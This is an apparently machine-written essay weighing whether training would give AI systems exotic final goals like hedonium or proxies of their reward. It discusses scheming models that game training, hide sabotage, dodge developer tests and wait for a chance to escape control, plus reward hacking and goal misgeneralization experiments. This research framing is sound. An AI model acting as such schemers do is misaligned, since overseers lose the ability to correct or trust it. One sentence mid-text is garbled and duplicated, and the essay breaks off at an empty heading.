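# Would AI systems want hedonium? Exotic final goals and the proxies that training selects

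## Hedonium, paperclips and what these examples were meant to show

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity often describe a powerful system with a strange aim, such as turning the universe into paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers have used these thought experiments since the early 2000s to make points about how goals and intelligence relate. They also raise the question of whether a real, powerful AI that went wrong would want something that odd, or something closer to what its developers scored it on in training. Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it steers towards it across many different situations, whether or not it feels anything.

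One of the odder candidates is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of mass and time. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the word to Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which counted pleasure per unit of energy instead. Shulman started from "computronium", mature computing hardware, and imagined conscious software pared down to the features that maximize pleasure. He wanted to estimate how good or bad a colonized galaxy would be for someone who counts only pleasure and pain, not to predict what a rogue AI would do. He thought that hedonium and its painful counterpart, "dolorium", would outweigh everything else in that estimate. The link to misbehaving AI appears in the hedonium entry on LessWrong, a forum and wiki about rationality and AI. According to that entry, a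 system programmed to "maximize happiness" might fill the universe with hedonium, an outcome that some people would welcome.

The paperclip maximizer is older and better known. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and would convert first the Earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The example appears in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. It illustrates the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and Bostrom picked paperclips because they are arbitrary.

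### A typed-in goal or a residue of training

Most people who hear the paperclip story assume that someone asked for paperclips and got far too many. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, tells it that way, with an AI "programmed with the goal" of maximizing paperclip production. In Bostrom's similar account from 2003, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and making paperclips becomes the machine's top-level goal. He assumed that designers would select a top-level goal, and he recommended that they build machines with an explicit goal structure so that a friendly goal would not change.

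On the other reading, nobody asks for paperclips. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* attributes this version to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could destroy humanity. The developers train the system towards a sensible goal, but its internal processes settle on a different one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. The system might value a molecular squiggle shaped like a paperclip, hence the new name. AI researchers call this an inner alignment failure, as distinct from an outer alignment failure, in which the developers choose a bad target.

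The wiki's account, in which the squiggle reading was the originally intended lesson and the typed-in reading is a popular misunderstanding, is less certain than it looks. An edit record on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, shows that the entry stated the original meaning as fact until an editor changed the sentence to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. Yudkowsky did mention a machine devoted to making paperclips in a mailing-list message of March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper, but he did not explain how the machine would come by its goal. Bostrom's paper clearly describes a design mistake, so people who took the story to be about a badly designed goal were following his published version.

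The two readings call for different evidence. To assess the danger of a typed-in goal, we would study how well people write instructions. The squiggle version, in which the goal is a residue of training, requires studying what training does to a system, and careful wording alone would not prevent it. Today's developers do not type a final goal into a model, so the squiggle version is the one that needs checking against how models are made.

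LessWrong's entry also contains an example that fits neither description well. Suppose an AI's final goal is to increase the number of smiles, because smiles accompany human happiness. Taken far enough, that goal could lead the AI to tile a galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The result looks as mad as the paperclips, but the goal has an ordinary origin as a proxy for something the developers cared about. An observer who saw only the result could not tell which kind of goal had produced it.

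### What orthogonality leaves open

The paperclip story needs some theory behind it, because people often doubt at first that anything so clever could want something so stupid. The theory starts with the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. A system pursues a terminal goal (or final goal) for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful and not because they love making it.

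Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and this skill does not determine what the ends are. He allowed some weak exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

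Häggström considers a more careful version of the objection that a clever machine would realize its goal is misguided, taken from a 2021 paper by Müller and Cannon. A superintelligence by definition outperforms humans in virtually every domain, including ethics, so it would reason about ethics better than people do and notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström agrees that the machine could reflect on its goal. But to decide whether another goal, such as preserving ecosystems, would be better, it needs a standard, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. It would therefore keep its goal in most cases, because switching would usually mean fewer paperclips. There are exceptions, such as when a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the maximizer changes its goal. Changing the goal may then be the best way to get paperclips. Häggström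 also admits that his reply leaves some issues unsettled if there are objective moral facts.

The reply seems sound to me-free reasoning about a system whose one clearly represented goal is paperclips.

The reply works for a system whose one clearly represented goal is paperclips. It gives a reason to think that such a system would keep its goal, but it doesn't explain how the system acquired that goal.

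The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals are possible, so it can't be used to estimate how likely each one is. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, narrows it to the claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist. A commenter on the EA Forum post *orthogonality is expensive* argues that a goal can be physically possible without being as likely as every other goal. Similarly, knowing that a four-digit lock accepts any code from 0000 to 9999 doesn't help us estimate how many owners choose their year of birth.

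Bostrom goes further in places, as when he calls it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that only calculates digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, because a few lines of code can specify the digits of pi but not human welfare. It is much less obvious if the goal comes from training, where how easy a goal is to instill depends on how readily training finds it.

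The other half of the theory is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals call for the same means. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* considers three deliberately unrealistic goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping one's own reward button pressed. Factories help with all three, because they can make computers, diamonds, or walls and weapons to guard the button. Staying in operation helps too. Bostrom lists five such means: self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

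A system has the strongest reason to acquire resources when its goal is open-ended, meaning that more resources always serve it better. But Bostrom argues that a modest goal may not be enough to prevent this. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check its count, as long as checking doesn't use up anything it cares about. Whether this would lead to catastrophe is disputed. But convergence does explain why the examples could be silly, because if the dangerous behaviour comes from the means, the story works with almost any final goal.

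### How developers make a current model

Bostrom offers three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want or do. We can look at the goals its designers successfully built in, at the human brain it was copied from, if it was copied from one, or at the means that are useful for nearly any goal. The first two fit a modern language model poorly, because its developers do not write its goals and it is not a copy of anyone's brain.

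Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed it text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any kind of document, including documents about paperclip maximizers. Developers usually then run a smaller round of the same training on examples of a helpful assistant at work.

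The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, often several times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, another model with a marking guide, or a person. The score is the reward, and training uses it to strengthen or weaken whatever produced the behaviour. Say the model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Two pass the tests and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training program makes the steps of each successful attempt more probable, with a weight of 0.75 (its score minus the average), and the steps of each failure less probable, with a weight of 0.25. It repeats this over a great many tasks.

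This procedure doesn't state a final goal anywhere. Developers do write documents about how a model should behave, but these influence the model through the examples and scores that developers base on them, or as text that the model reads. Any goals the model has must come from the adjustments to its weights.

A proxy is something that correlated with high reward in training but differs from what the developers wanted. For example, if the developers of a coding model want software that works, and the grader checks whether the software passes certain tests, then passing the tests is a proxy for working. A proxy-pursuing system organizes its behaviour around one or more proxies. An exotic terminal goal, by contrast, is a final goal far from both what the developers intended and anything that training rewarded, as hedonium would be for a coding model.

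Scores alone may not determine which of these a model ends up with. Suppose there are three coding models. One aims at working software, one aims at passing tests, and one aims at paperclips but writes good code because it expects good scores to keep it in use. If they behave identically on every training task, they receive identical rewards. Which one training produces then depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others that score equally well. Similarly, ten points on a straight line also lie on infinitely many wavy curves, so a curve-fitting method that returns the line has a bias towards lines. The case for exotic goals therefore depends heavily on the inductive bias of training, which the orthogonality thesis does not cover.

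### Three meanings of "prominent"

Someone who says that exotic goals will be prominent among AI systems could mean that a good share of all the models developers train will have them. They could also mean that such goals will be common among systems with real influence, the ones that run companies, write most of the software or control weapons. Or they could mean that exotic goals will be responsible for much of the risk, even if few systems have them.

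Strange goals can be more or less common among influential AI systems than among all trained systems, because developers test models and discard many of them. If testing catches strange goals, they will be rarer among the influential systems. They could be more common if systems that have them behave especially well in tests. One company may also run millions of copies of a single model. If that model has a strange goal, all the copies will share it, even if the goal appeared in only one training run out of a hundred.

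The share of the risk that comes from exotic goals depends on how dangerous each kind of goal is, as well as how common it is. As an invented example, suppose 1 in 100 influential systems has an exotic, open-ended goal and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other 99 pursue ordinary proxies and have a 0.1% chance each. The exotic system then contributes 0.5 expected catastrophes and the other 99 contribute about 0.1 in total, so the exotic system accounts for about five sixths of the expected harm. If each ordinary system instead had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the 99 would contribute almost 5 expected catastrophes, and the exotic system's share would fall to about 9%.

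## Whether an arbitrary final goal could survive training

The share of influential systems with an exotic goal depends first on whether such a goal can survive training. Graders don't reward a coding model for having paperclips as its final goal. The best-developed argument that the goal could survive anyway concerns a model that writes good code only as a means to getting paperclips.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines training-gaming, in which a model understands the process that is training it and deliberately aims for a good score. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it does this to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a system that has coherent goals, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than a person, and was trained by ordinary methods on long and varied real-world tasks. He describes this number as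 a gut estimate. It covers schemers with any goal, so the chance of a schemer that wants paperclips or hedonium must be lower.

### From a long-term goal to a good score

Applied to exotic goals, the argument has four steps:

1. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well in training, because good scores keep it in use and keep its goal intact until it can pursue that goal freely.
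2. Such a system earns the same rewards as one that wants what the developers want, so training can't tell them apart.
3. There are vastly more goals of this kind than there are intended goals or proxies.
4. So training will probably produce a system with one of them.

Carlsmith's running example is a model that scores points for collecting gold coins during training episodes. He defines an episode as the period over which training pressures the model to care about consequences. A model that wants coins during the episode will collect them. So will a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all of time, if it expects that collecting coins now will lead to more paperclips later. The same reasoning applies if it wants staples or happiness instead of paperclips, so a model that wants hedonium could also collect coins. A model that wants paperclips only for the next few days has much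 less reason to do so.

Step 1 is less certain than it looks. Playing along achieves nothing unless the goal survives training and the model later has enough power to advance it, and Carlsmith has doubts about both. Training keeps adjusting the weights of a model that is playing along, and those adjustments may change its goals. He compares this to someone who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering their brain to make them stack better. That person might well end up obsessed with bricks, or favoring very different charities.

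Suppose GPT-6 is too weak to escape human control but GPT-8 will be strong enough. GPT-6 would then have to influence the values of GPT-7, which would have to influence those of GPT-8, with people checking at each stage.

Step 1 might still hold if a model trusted later AIs to share power with it, or if it valued surviving even with different goals. But these motives are more specific, and each added requirement shortens the list of goals that step 3 relies on.

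A weaker argument often goes by the same name. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, argues that training on outward behaviour leaves many details of a system's goals open, so we should not expect to get the particular goal we wanted. This could be right without supporting the case for hedonium, because a coding model that cares about passing tests has also missed the intended goal.

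### Does it matter how many goals there are?

Steps 3 and 4 move from "there are more of them" to "we will probably get one". Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he does not accept it as it stands. Suppose Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which food Bob likes, we can infer little about where he ate from the number of restaurants, because he may have chosen the cuisine first. Training may likewise favour whole classes of model.

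Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so scheming deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that the argument is unprincipled.

Belrose and Pope argued against both versions in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay. Their main argument is a parody that applies the same reasoning to overfitting, in which a neural network memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones. A network that gets new examples right has to compute something fairly specific, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on them. There are therefore far more ways to overfit, so by the logic of the counting argument, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

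One network learned four-digit addition from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of those functions get almost every other pair wrong, so counting them would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems. Counting would also lead us to expect bigger networks to do worse, since they can represent more bad functions, but wider networks usually do better on new examples.

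Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad functions, citing an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were close to those of the good networks, yet ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of the test examples right.

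This is strong evidence against step 4 as a general rule. If training picked evenly among all the functions that fit its examples, modern AI would not work.

*counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to raise another problem, which is how to decide what counts as one goal. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle around it, and the chance that a random straight line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how the line is picked. Similarly, the number of possible goals depends on how we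 separate them, because we could count "maximize happiness" as one goal or as a million, one for each definition of happiness.

Several commenters on that post thought it went too far. One argued that goals that are good for humans make up a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any sensible way of laying them out. The post's author agreed that such counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train real systems. Most possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal cleverer than a mouse would not give it legs, yet clever animals with legs are common because evolution favored them. Even if the commenter is right, the count groups proxies and exotic goals together as bad for humans, so we can't use it to tell which of them to expect.

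The overfitting parody also has a weakness. An overfitted network does badly on the first new batch of examples, but a competent schemer would get those right too, because it is trying to score well. As a commenter on the AI Optimists essay pointed out, every goal is compatible with the training problems if giving the right answers is the best way to serve it. So the addition network shows that training strongly favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, but not whether it favours an honest model or a schemer.

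Belrose and Pope give two reasons to doubt that training would produce schemers. First, they describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Second, they say that networks tend towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it sees a subtle sign that it could now escape. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

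The two reasons given for that figure seem too brief to justify such confidence in it. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can work through a long chain of steps in the text, so the depth of the network limits it less, though overseers may then be able to read the plan.

Belrose and Pope also object that the goals being counted may not correspond to anything inside the model. In the counting argument, the model is a general planning engine with a slot that could hold "paperclips" or "hedonium" as easily as "working code". They think training is unlikely to build such an engine, because serving any possible goal would require keeping information that is useless for the job at hand, and a specialized network does that job more efficiently. Carlsmith also expects real models to be messier than that. If they are right, swapping one goal for another would mean rebuilding much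 of the model.

### Weighing the goals

Defenders of counting arguments mostly reply that they never meant to treat all goals as equally likely. They say each goal should be weighted by the inductive bias of training, so goals that training finds more readily count for more. If all the candidates score equally well, the odds are the ratio of the total weights on each side.

As an invented example, suppose there are about a million exotic goals (2²⁰) and a single proxy, such as passing the tests, has a weight of 2⁻¹², or 1 in 4,096. The table shows how the odds change with the weight of each exotic goal.

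| Weight of each exotic goal | Total weight of all 2²⁰ | Weight of the proxy | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹² | 256 to 1 for the proxy |
| 2⁻³² | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻¹² | even |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹² | 4 to 1 for an exotic goal |

Every row has a million exotic goals and one proxy. Training is very likely to produce the proxy in the top row, but less likely than not to produce it in the bottom row. We therefore can't tell whether the proxy or an exotic goal is more likely without knowing the weight on each goal. Nobody has measured weights like these for the goals of a large model.

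A longer list of exotic goals does not necessarily make it more likely that training produces one of them. One common way to assign weights is by simplicity, halving the weight for every extra bit of information that a description needs. Picking out one goal from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) takes 20 bits, so each goal gets 2⁻²⁰ of the weight of the general arrangement, "have some long-term goal and game training on its behalf". Together, the goals have exactly the weight of that arrangement. If the list had a billion goals, each would weigh about a thousand times less and the total would stay the same. A commenter on the AI Optimists essay made a similar point when he called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin.

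Under this weighting, the result depends on how readily training builds the arrangement, not on the length of the list. The arrangement's weight is lower than the proxy's in the top row of the table, where it is 2⁻²⁰, but higher in the bottom row, where it is 2⁻¹⁰.

Training scores can also change the odds if some candidate goals score better than others. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training halved the number of remaining possibilities, 100 steps that removed only schemer-like goals would be enough to overcome that ratio, and he suggests that a very large training run may involve more than a million steps. But a step that removes half of the schemer-like goals and half of the others leaves the ratio unchanged. The argument is therefore reassuring only if step 2 is false, meaning that schemers do at least slightly worse in training or the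 inductive bias is against them.

### What gaming costs and what a simple goal saves

A schemer has to do extra work to get from "I want paperclips" to "I should do well here", and it has to keep checking whether it is time to stop pretending. If it also sabotages things in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. But a schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and a simple goal might take fewer of the network's parameters (mostly its weights) and leave more for the task. Carlsmith tries to compare this extra work with the parameters a simpler goal might save.

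He starts with a model that has a trillion parameters. He assumes that at most 1% of them store concepts about as complicated as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. A schemer that lacked the concept of honesty would therefore save almost no parameters. In practice it would need the concept anyway, because it has to know what the graders are looking for.

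A schemer can use fewer parameters only for whatever connects a concept to the model's motivation, a sort of internal pointer that marks the concept as the thing to pursue. Fifty bits are enough to point to any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

To estimate how much extra reasoning scheming requires, Carlsmith supposes that a model can take up to 10,000 steps of thought in sequence before it produces an output, and that deciding to game training uses ten of them. That is 0.1% of its thinking, a thousand times the share of parameters he allowed for the concept of honesty. He concludes that schemers probably lose more from the extra reasoning than they gain from having simple goals.

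The direction seems plausible to me only in the weak sense that the saving is tiny, since a share of thinking time and a share of parameters are different quantities.

A model might also scheme in parallel with its task, or conclude once that it should do well in training and then rely on that conclusion as a habit. The habit would take little computation, but once it produced good scores by itself, further training could remove the paperclip goal behind it without lowering the scores.

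The simplicity argument also has the odd implication that, if training strongly favours simple goals whatever route it takes, we should expect models to want the simplest long-term thing there is, regardless of what they were trained on. Carlsmith's example is a model that learned by collecting gold coins and ends up wanting to maximize hydrogen. He is sceptical, and the usual stories about schemers involve goals more closely connected to training, such as getting gold or satisfying curiosity. Someone could reply that concepts the model used a lot in training are easier to turn into goals. That would explain why a model might want gold, but it would favour the intended goal and the reward even more, because training brings those up most.

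### Would a fanatic get caught?

Some critics of the paperclip story argue that a system that pursues such a goal too early will be deleted. Imagine a system that buys supplies for a hospital and has paperclips as its final goal. If it orders a few more boxes than anyone needs, nobody will notice. If it spends the drug budget on paperclips, somebody will switch it off within days. If it takes over the world, it can have all the paperclips it is able to make. Critics call the wide range of crimes between the padded order and the takeover the "deletion valley", because those crimes end with the system's deletion. Developers keep the systems that behave and build the next ones from them, so a system that commits such crimes before it can take over leaves no successors.

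A fixed goal also puts a system at a disadvantage. The paperclip system has to plot while it works, while a rival that just does the purchasing can put all its effort into that. If the hospital decides to retrain its system to manage laundry, the rival has no reason to object. The paperclip system has a reason to resist even if it will probably fail, because retraining could mean the end of everything it wants, and systems that resist get deleted. A system with changeable goals therefore does the same work with less effort and survives more upgrades.

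This argument assumes that abilities grow slowly and that taking over the world is hard. A system that went from harmless to unstoppable between two rounds of testing would skip the valley. The argument is also strongest for systems that learn by trial and error, since they have to try moderately harmful acts before very harmful ones. A system that can plan could recognize what it would gain beyond the valley without first passing through it.

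The obvious reply is that a patient training-gamer does not get caught. Carlsmith notes that a schemer can behave exactly like a model that wants high scores for their own sake until a clear opportunity arises. Deleting the systems that rebel early would then leave the patient ones in place. If the filter does nothing else, it makes fanatics rarer, but those that remain are harder to spot.

Waiting has drawbacks, however. Carlsmith compares a schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state, where the police control much of what the plotter sees and keep staging fake opportunities. A schemer that checks for openings too often will do worse at its tasks. One that waits until it is certain of an opening may spend years doing useful work for its overseers, including work on keeping AI under control, and the opening may never come. Hiding also doesn't protect it from the laundry job,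 because developers retrain well-behaved systems too. Still, a system with a very ambitious goal might accept poor odds, particularly if it loses little by playing along.

### Where the long-term goal would come from

A model can't game training for the sake of paperclips until it both wants paperclips and understands that developers are training it. If it wants paperclips before it understands this, it will look for them in the coin game, collect few coins and score badly, and training will weaken whatever made it do that. The desire could survive if it had no effect on behaviour, but then training wouldn't strengthen it either.

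A version of the rewarded goal that extends beyond the episode could survive training much more easily than an arbitrary goal. "Get gold coins over all time" and "get gold coins in this episode" lead to the same behaviour as long as the model has no chance to give up coins in this episode for more coins later. Carlsmith thinks goals may well have no time limit unless something in training supplies one. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may still care whether a problem gets solved after that. But it will score badly if it spends the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century.

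Developers could test for stretched goals by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and penalizing it if it accepts. This works best before the model understands its situation, because afterwards a schemer would recognize the test and decline the offer. Developers may not know when the model gains that understanding. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about how people train AI before its reinforcement learning starts, so the time for useful testing may be short. Developers would also have to think of all the goals worth testing for.

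A model could also understand its training before it develops the goal. Carlsmith describes a scientist AI that knows about its training and doesn't game it, but gradually comes to want to understand as much about the universe as it can. It then realizes that it will learn more in the long run if it cooperates with training for now. Or a model with a mix of coin-related habits might reflect on them and decide that it really wants as many coins as possible, forever.

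On a third route, training itself creates the long-term goal because a schemer would score better. For example, a model that is curious only about the current episode might lose points for it. Making it curious about the whole future would give it a reason to game training, which would raise its score. But training changes a model in tiny steps, favoring those that improve the score. Extending the model's curiosity from an hour to an hour and a minute gives it no reason to scheme, so that step may not improve the score. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but doesn't think it rules the route out, since people have also found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve by small steps.

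These routes produce a model that pursues gold, knowledge or solved problems on an enormous scale, and none leads naturally to hedonium. The resulting goals are proxies with their time limits removed. They may be just as dangerous as a goal of making paperclips, but we could reasonably guess them from what the model was rewarded for.

Once a schemer is gaming training, it behaves the same whether it wants gold or hydrogen, so its scores no longer depend on which goal it has. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the observation that the goal could then "float around", and a bias towards simplicity might push it towards something unrelated to coins. This is probably the best route from ordinary training to an arbitrary goal. But it also undermines the motive for gaming, because a model that wants gold and expects this drift has little reason to game training if its successor will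 want hydrogen.

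## How training can instil a stand-in for the intended goal

Pursuing a proxy earns a model reward directly, so training strengthens the tendency to pursue it. The model doesn't have to hide anything to get through training. Problems start later, in situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions.

When a proxy and the intended goal earn identical scores in training, inductive bias helps decide which one the model learns. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that chance also matters, for example through the network's random initial weights. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an exact condition for such a tie. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every version of it that training uses, the two goals have exactly the same best strategies.

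Goal misgeneralization happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that matched the intended goal only in training. One example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learns to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary breakdown in competence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the bot and collected penalties. It did far worse than an agent that moves at random, even though its input included its past rewards.

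### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to show this. They trained neural networks to play simple video games from screen pixels, in randomly generated levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else scores. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

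This behaviour fits both "go right" and "go to the wall", so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward, gave its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall. One training run had produced different stand-ins for the coin in two parts of the same system.

In the maze experiment, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed randomly in a patch around that corner, and these mice still relied on location unless the patch was quite large.

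Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, uses a version of this maze to compare goals that fit the training: "get the cheese", "go to the top right, then get the cheese", and "get the cheese if it is in the top right, and otherwise avoid it". The network learned the second. Kokotajlo thinks that predicting which goal is easiest for a network to learn is more an art than a science.

Later work supports his caution. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape tended to matter more than colour for 108 maze agents trained to reach objects such as red crosses and black rings. The agents' preferences were orderly enough that a single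 score for each object could predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often for about 90% of held-out pairs.

Keys and Chests is a maze game in which every chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward. An agent was trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where it always made sense to pick up any key, and then tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

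Each of these agents learned a goal that had gone along with reward in training, such as moving right, reaching the corner or collecting keys, rather than an arbitrary one. This is only weak evidence that training produces proxies rather than exotic goals, because the levels contained very few things to pursue. Shah and colleagues also point out that they designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence about how often it happens by accident.

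### Evidence from language models

Shah and colleagues found an early case that involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues. In each, the computer asks for two unknown values before working out an expression such as x + y − 3. When they gave Gopher 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?" before the answer.

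In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models that would generalize badly. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice question and first trained a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. After this training, the model played each character about half the time.

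Reinforcement learning then trained the model on label A only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model took on the Alice character almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% that Gemma had scored before the experiment. Under label B, accuracy on the same questions fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer them, but training had selected a character that refuses to under that label.

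The researchers also analysed an idealized case in which a model is a mixture of fixed policies (rules for what to do in each situation). Policy i accounts for a share wᵢ of the behaviour and earns an average reward of rᵢ, and the mixture's average reward is r̄. Each share is proportional to e raised to a number that training changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Policies that earn less than the best ones eventually disappear.

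The formula also implies that when two policies earn the same above-average reward, the one that was more common at the start extends its lead. Suppose a coding model starts out aiming at working software 30% of the time, aiming at passing tests 20% of the time, and writing bad code the other 50%. The first two policies score 1 and the third scores 0, so the average is 0.5. The probability of aiming at working software then grows at a rate of 0.30 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15, and the probability of aiming at passing tests grows at 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10.

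Real training also changes the policies, so this may not carry over. If it does, reinforcement learning is less likely to select a goal that hardly influenced the model's behaviour beforehand, which would make hedonium a less likely final goal.

The Alice and Bob experiment shows that a language model can learn to do a task in one setting and refuse it in another, even if training never rewards a wrong answer. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces this behaviour, because the researchers themselves put both characters into the model. Barzdukas and colleagues cite several other studies in which training a language model on a narrow set of tasks changed its behaviour well beyond those tasks.

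Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested what happens when the reward is faulty. They rewrote a set of classic safety puzzles as text so that language models could play them. Each puzzle has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden one that measures what the designers want. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap between the two in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that scored well on the observed reward, and they settled on it before discovering safer ones. Neither prompts to explore nor a training bonus for varied behaviour solved the problem.

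### A wrong reward, or a right one wrongly generalized

Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles involve an outer alignment failure, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls goal misspecification. The coin and cheese experiments did not have this problem. The grader gave points only for the coin, which was what the researchers wanted. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as underspecified rather than incorrect, since more than one goal fitted it.

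Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two problems apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward. Suppose a coding model writes a program that contains only the answers to the tests. If the grader only runs the tests, the program gets full marks, and the developers have rewarded the wrong thing. Now suppose that engineers graded every training task correctly, but code that passed the tests always worked in those tasks. On a new project with poor tests, the model might then ship broken code that passes them. The engineers would give that code a low score, so the reward was right and the model generalized wrongly from it.

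Real cases can be harder to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suspect that training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted nearly everything the model saw. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward was wrong.

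The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the intended goal and a proxy score equally well in training, more varied training can add cases where the intended goal scores higher. But if the grader wrongly scores the proxy higher, and does so in the new cases too, more training makes the problem worse.

### How a means becomes an end

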